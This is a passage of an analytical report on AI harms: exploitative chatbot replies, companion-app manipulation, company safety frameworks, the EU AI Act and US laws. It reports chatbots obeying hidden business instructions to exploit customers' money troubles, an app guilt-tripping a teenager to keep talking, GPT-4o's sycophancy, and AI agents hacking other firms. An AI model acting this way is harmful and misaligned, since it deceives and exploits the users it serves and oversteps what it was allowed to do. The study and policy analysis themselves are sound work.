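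System-theoretic process analysis suits the app better because it can find hazards when nothing has broken. A team starts with a loss it wants to prevent, such as a child's dependence on the app. It then asks which decisions could lead to that loss, and whether the people making them would learn that it was happening. At the companion company, managers reward long conversations and receive figures on sales and the time users spend in the app, but not on users' sleep or friendships. The team would identify this missing information as a hazard even though the software works as intended.

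In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues asked 30 industry practitioners for their reactions to both methods. They concluded that the methods could help structure assessments of social and ethical risks, but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. In a later case study, they applied both methods to image generators and found social hazards as well as technical ones. This suggests that the methods help teams notice problems, but doesn't show that they reduce harm.

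### Equivalents for dehumanisation and exploitation

Existing measures capture only parts of dehumanisation. Detectors flag dehumanising language, and questionnaires such as Kim and McGill's measure how people see humans in general. Neither would show whether a lender treats an applicant as a mere data profile.

An auditor could test more directly whether anyone at a lender considers what applicants say when they appeal. She could send the lender 100 trial appeals, half of which contain a decisive new fact, such as a permanent job. If the lender reverses 40 of those 50 decisions and only 2 of the others, someone is taking the new facts into account. If it reverses 2 in each group, the new facts are not affecting its decisions.

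*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests one form of exploitation, in which a business's chatbot uses a customer's difficulties against them. The researchers collected 619,600 replies from 15 models in 540 everyday scenarios. In one, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without special instructions, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the airline's hidden instructions told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

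The researchers first found out which option each model preferred, then told it to promote the other one. They also compared each customer who mentioned a difficulty with one who said the opposite, for instance that money was not an issue. In an invented example, the instruction raises the share of replies that use what the customer disclosed from 2% to 20% among poor customers, and from 1% to 9% among comfortable ones. Those are increases of 18 and 8 percentage points, so the extra effect on poor customers is 10 points.

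Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the business's option, and 12 used customers' distress or shortage of money to do so. Among the nine open-source models, the extra effect was 10.4 points for shortage of money and 6.7 for distress. Customers who said they had nobody to talk to fared no worse than those with family and friends, so the test provides no evidence that these models target lonely customers. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the business's option in at most 2.1% of replies, so this behaviour is avoidable.

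Two language models judged the replies. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.85 on whether a reply promoted the option and 0.60 on whether it exploited the customer's situation. The second figure is below Krippendorff's limit for even tentative conclusions. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to detect exploitation, using only replies on which the judges agreed. The best were right 79% of the time.

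The test measures manipulation that targets a vulnerability, but not whether the terms of a deal are fair. The girl the companion app openly charges $30 for a $5 upgrade would not count as exploited. Neither would the app's contractors, because their pay never appears in a chat. An auditor could compare payslips with a reference wage without using a model as a judge, but people would still disagree about which wage is fair.

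### Whether scores misdescribe dignity and fairness

One objection is that scoring dignity or fairness misrepresents them. A score implies that indignity comes in amounts, and that enough convenience for other users can make up for it. But if a lender refuses to hear a customer, her complaint is about how it treated her, and that complaint is just as strong if a million other customers got their loans faster. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that their own work carries related dangers, since classifying harms can oversimplify them, and comparing an event with others can make it seem less important than it was to the people it affected.

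The objection is convincing against scores that combine everything. The Overall Harm Score in *DarkPatterns-LLM* weights the intensity of manipulation at 40%, the effect on the worst-affected group at 30% and predicted effects over time at 30%. A lie that deeply insults one person and has no lasting effect would lose much of its score on the last item. The weights reflect a moral view about what matters, which nobody can check by collecting more data.

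This objection is less convincing against simple counts. A court doesn't have to put a value on a fair trial to record how many prisoners never saw a lawyer. Similarly, a lender can count the applicants whose appeals nobody read without claiming to have measured their dignity. Refusing to count also has drawbacks, as OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o showed.

A company can still misuse counts by treating a low number as permission. For some wrongs, such as lying to a child to keep her talking, an outright ban makes more sense than an acceptable rate. The company would then count cases to check whether it is obeying the ban.

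## How company frameworks and laws treat these harms

The largest AI developers mostly deal with manipulation by setting capability thresholds. If a model reaches one, the company must add safeguards before releasing it. The European Union bans some manipulation, while US states mostly require warnings and safety procedures. Most of these rules cover manipulation or the exploitation of users, but few cover dehumanisation and almost none cover data workers.

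### Manipulation in company frameworks

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a level of ability at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably result in additional harm "at severe scale", for which Google gives no figure.

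Google tests a new model before its first release. If the results come close to the level, staff assess the risk and write a response plan. If the model reaches the level, the company will release it to the public only after an internal body accepts a safety case, an argument that the safeguards make the risk acceptable.

Google DeepMind said the threshold applied its own research on manipulation. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests of models' ability to manipulate people, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). But Google still calls the threshold exploratory. In April 2026 it added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. This tier covers weapons and systems that might escape human control, but not manipulation. Google also classes manipulation as misuse by "threat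 actors", a description that doesn't clearly fit a lawful business whose own product manipulates customers.

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, dropped persuasion from the categories of risk that the company tracks most closely. A tracked risk must meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the model's ability to severe harm.
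- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- People could not already cause the same harm with the tools available in 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't fit the criteria, but didn't say which ones it failed. It seems most likely to have failed the last two, since propaganda is old and usually works slowly enough for others to answer it. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from. It pointed to its investigations of influence operations and its ban on using its products to manipulate political views.

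Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the clearer categories in OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework, while others criticised the removal of persuasion. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes the removal as the only big change its author could not accept.

OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o nine days after the date on the framework. Keeping the old category would probably not have stopped the update, because the category concerned a model's ability to change people's minds, and flattery mostly confirms what they already think. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch.

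Manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's documents in May 2026 because of new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework lists harmful manipulation alongside cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It describes three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it may handle better by monitoring models after release. Its examples of manipulation include influence operations and election interference, but not products that manipulate their own users.

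Anthropic also has one voluntary framework and another for legal compliance. The voluntary one, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not for manipulation. Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025 as a response to the Californian law and did not list manipulation among the risks. By July 2026, it had added manipulation to the list. The EU code is a likely reason, because it names manipulation as a risk and the Californian law does not.

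| Document | Treatment of manipulation | Scale of harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Google's safety framework, April 2026 | Exploratory threshold | "Severe", with no figure |
| OpenAI's voluntary framework, April 2025 | Removed | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI's compliance framework, May 2026 | Listed, without tiers | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident |
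| Anthropic's voluntary policy, July 2026 | Not included | Threats to humanity's existence or to the stability of global systems |

### Why thresholds for catastrophes can miss common harms

Suppose a companion app has 200 million users. Each year, they spend an average of $20 each on upgrades they regret, and one in a million dies by suicide who would otherwise have lived. That adds up to $4 billion and 200 deaths a year, both far above the figures in OpenAI's compliance framework. But no single incident involves more than one death or a few dollars, so a team looking for a catastrophe could examine every case and never find one.

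Capability thresholds are also based on what a model can do, but many of these harms depend on how a product is set up. A product built on a small, outdated model can still send messages begging a user not to leave. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o tended to flatter users, but it was no better at persuasion than many other models. A company could therefore keep its models below every capability threshold and still release a product that manipulates people.

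When a model has reached a threshold, Google's rules for accepting a risk let the company consider whether a rival's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards, since releasing its own model would then add little risk. This makes sense for instructions that anyone can get elsewhere. Applied to companion apps, it would let each company excuse its own manipulation by pointing to the others.

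There are still good reasons to keep these frameworks narrow. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. A safety team that must examine every way a chatbot could upset someone may have less time for the risk of biological weapons. The harms also call for different remedies. Withholding a model makes sense if its release could help someone start an epidemic, but a company can correct a pleading chatbot within days. Google argues similarly about securing its models against theft, saying that harm from manipulation develops relatively slowly and that society can defend itself.

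These arguments justify dealing with everyday harms outside the framework for catastrophes, but they don't justify giving the teams responsible for them less power. If the team that studies emotional dependence can only advise, while the team that studies weapons can stop a launch, commercial pressure will tend to override the advice. OpenAI's promise to let behavioural problems block a launch is therefore more relevant to most users than whether its framework for catastrophes covers persuasion.

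### What the EU bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits two practices that are close to manipulation and exploitation. A regulator must establish every element in the relevant column.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Means | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
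| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | Materially distorts behaviour |
| Harm | Causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to |

Both provisions apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or merely its effect, so a company can't escape the ban by showing that it never wanted to distort anyone's behaviour. The word "purposefully" in Article 5(1)(a) seems to require intent, but the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone planning it. The guidelines show how the Commission interprets the law but don't bind the courts.

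The guidelines also distinguish prohibited distortion from "lawful persuasion", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Accurately describing a product to someone who then buys it would normally count as lawful persuasion.

Regulators mostly give extreme examples. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, mentions chatbots that promote self-harm, toys that encourage children to attempt dangerous challenges, and systems that target older people with scams. Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI* adds systems that advertise predatory financial products to people in low-income areas. The companion app is a more useful test because it does nothing so blatant.

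### The companion app under Article 5

The app begs a fifteen-year-old girl not to go to bed, then offers her an upgrade. Under Article 5(1)(a), the first question is whether the pleading is a prohibited technique. It is plausibly manipulative because it works through guilt, and it may be deceptive if she believes the app will really be sad. It isn't subliminal, since she reads every word. The company rewarded long conversations but never told the model to plead, and the guidelines suggest that the lack of an instruction doesn't excuse the company.

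The regulator must then show that the pleading impairs her ability to make an informed decision and changes what she does. To test whether it changes behaviour, the regulator could compare users who receive the plea with users who receive a neutral goodnight, as De Freitas and colleagues did. The company could argue that she would have stayed up anyway, or that she understood the choice and preferred to keep talking. The second argument would be harder to refute.

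The biggest obstacle to applying the ban is showing significant harm. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), there must be a plausible or reasonably likely causal link between the distorted behaviour and the harm, and dark patterns count only if they are likely to cause significant harm. Ten minutes of lost sleep is too little, but the Act's introductory text mentions harms that build up over time, and under the guidelines regulators should consider how long harms last and whether they can be reversed. Losing thirty-three hours of sleep over a school year is therefore a stronger case, and a lasting dependence that drives away the user's friends is stronger still.

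Article 5(1)(b) fits the girl's case better. She is vulnerable because of her age, and the regulator doesn't have to show that the technique was hidden, deceptive or purposeful. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that "vulnerabilities" include emotional as well as cognitive and physical susceptibility. The regulator would still have to prove distortion and significant harm.

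A lonely man of forty would have less protection. His loneliness may keep him talking, but it isn't a matter of age or disability, and the guidelines don't count it as a "specific social or economic situation" because anybody can be lonely. He would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

The Act also uses "exploit" more narrowly than philosophers do. If the company openly charges the girl $30 for an upgrade that costs others $5, it takes unfair advantage of her. But the ban would not clearly apply, because the company may not have distorted her behaviour and losing $25 a month is probably not significant harm. The ban also would not cover the blood-pressure app, which wronged its user without significantly harming him.

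### Dates and enforcement in the EU

The bans have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to impose fines for breaking them since August 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes the enforcement system as highly fragmented. No authority seems to have announced a fine against a companion app under either provision.

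The makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to such things as public health, safety and fundamental rights. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the research organisation METR based largely on the code, shows how this works for manipulation. Under this framework, a company always assesses four risks: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines tiers of capability, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and specifies the safeguards each tier requires.

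The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. An election campaign run by chatbots fits this definition well. A companion app that keeps its users awake reaches a large population, but it is hard to call strategic. A company must also look for systemic risks beyond the four the code names. Mass emotional dependence could qualify as a risk to public health, but the company largely decides whether to treat it as one. These duties fall on the maker of the underlying model, which is often not the company that sells the app.

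The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 1 September the Commission sent more than 30 companies requests for information about safety, security and copyright.

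The first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules involves hacking rather than manipulation. It concerns OpenAI and Anthropic (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is investigating the two companies after their AI agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. A regulator investigating emotional dependence would have neither the obvious victim nor the records that a hack provides.

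### Guidance and state laws in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published a *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* that lists twelve risks for companies to manage. Under "human-AI configuration" it includes over-reliance on a system and "emotional entanglement" with it. It also lists degrading content and homogenisation, which is close to the worry about many people depending on the same model. The profile is voluntary, so it serves mainly as a checklist.

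California's companion chatbot law of October 2025, to which the state made additions in September 2026, has more force. The 2025 text requires companies to:

- tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referring users to crisis services
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours of continuing conversation, to take a break
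- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct

People who suffer an injury because of a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

These rules would help a suicidal teenager more than the girl in the invented case. She already knows that the app is a machine, and if she talks to it for two hours each evening, she will never see a reminder to take a break. An early draft of the bill restricted reward schedules designed to keep users engaged, but legislators removed this restriction, and the 2025 text has no general ban on pleading with a child to stay. New York's similar law on companions requires reminders for adults too.

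Bye and Kuhlmann object that the Californian and New York laws presume that people who form relationships with chatbots are confused. They distinguish warning people about a product from telling them how to interpret their own experience. Their objection has some force against repeated reminders to adults who already know they are talking to software, but little against a procedure for responding to suicidal users, which assumes nothing about what users believe. Bye and Kuhlmann also cite China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI services, which prohibit companies from engineering emotional dependence. This prohibition addresses the real complaint about companion apps more directly, but some platforms responded by removing companion functions, which cut off millions of users. A ban on specific tactics, such as guilt-tripping users who say goodbye, would be less likely to have that effect.

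New York also regulates prices that an algorithm sets for an individual. Since November 2025, most businesses that use a customer's personal data to set such prices must display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". A violation can cost up to $1,000. The law exempts some financial businesses and insurers, and taxi apps that use location data only to calculate a fare from distance and time. The notice makes a deal less deceptive, because customers learn that they might get a better price elsewhere, but it doesn't necessarily make the deal fairer. The companion company could print the notice next to its $30 offer and still charge the girl six times the normal price.

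Older consumer law is broader. The Federal Trade Commission can act against an unfair practice if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In a 1980 policy statement, the commission accepted that a small harm to a large number of people can be a substantial injury. Thresholds for catastrophes leave out this kind of harm. However, the commission has to choose to bring a case. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) mentions a 67-page complaint to the commission about companion apps, but a complaint doesn't establish anything until the commission acts on it.

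### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

In October 2026, several state attorneys general sued OpenAI. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also faces private suits over alleged harms. It has announced protections for younger users, such as parental controls.

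The states may find it easier to prove that OpenAI misled the public about safety than to prove what ChatGPT did to people. For the safety claim, they can compare OpenAI's advertising with its internal test results. But to show that ChatGPT caused someone's delusions, they would have to rule out that the person was already becoming ill, which chat logs alone can't do. A court could therefore find that OpenAI made misleading claims without deciding how often chatbots make people unwell.

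### Laws that cover dehumanisation

None of the company thresholds concerns dehumanisation, and the AI Act addresses only some forms of it. Article 5 bans some kinds of social scoring, in which someone's behaviour in one part of life leads to unjustified bad treatment in another. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announces that the Act now covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Making a fake nude image of a classmate treats her as an object in several of Nussbaum's senses, including denial of autonomy and violability. The ban doesn't extend to employers that manage staff like machine parts.

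Data protection law comes closer to the argument from dignity. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, for example, but it must let the person put their case to a human and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

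The woman whose new job was missing from her loan form could therefore ask someone to consider it, though a reviewer who merely approves the model's recommendation might technically comply with the law. A lender might also avoid Article 22 by having an employee glance at the score before making each decision.

### Laws that cover data workers and data subjects

No threshold or ban described so far covers the contractors who label the girl's conversations, because nobody has distorted their behaviour and low pay isn't a capability of a model. Anthropic requires its suppliers to follow a code of conduct that covers labour and human rights, and to apply equivalent standards in their own supply chains. Such a code can help if the company checks that suppliers obey it, but a worker generally can't sue to enforce a promise between two companies.

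Labour law gives workers rights of their own, but usually only within the jurisdiction that passed it. An EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, restricts automated monitoring and requires a human to take decisions such as closing a worker's account. It also forbids platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state. The directive covers work done in the EU, so it protects a delivery rider or data labeller in Madrid, but a labeller in Nairobi depends on Kenyan law. The moderators' long case against Meta there shows how difficult it can be to establish which company is the employer.

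Supply-chain laws are meant to close this gap by making large companies responsible for conditions at their suppliers. Germany and France already have such laws. An EU directive will require the largest companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers and take steps to end them, but legislators have narrowed it, and it will apply only from July 2029. It will cover companies based outside the EU if their annual turnover in the EU is more than €1.5 billion, so whether an American AI developer must look into its labellers' conditions will depend on how much it sells there.

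People whose conversations become training data can rely on data protection law. Mills reports that Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million, partly over inadequate age checks. A similar authority could ask the invented company for its legal basis for letting contractors read what a child confides. That would address the child's privacy but not the contractors' wages. A company with a valid legal basis could also still use what she confides to sell her more.
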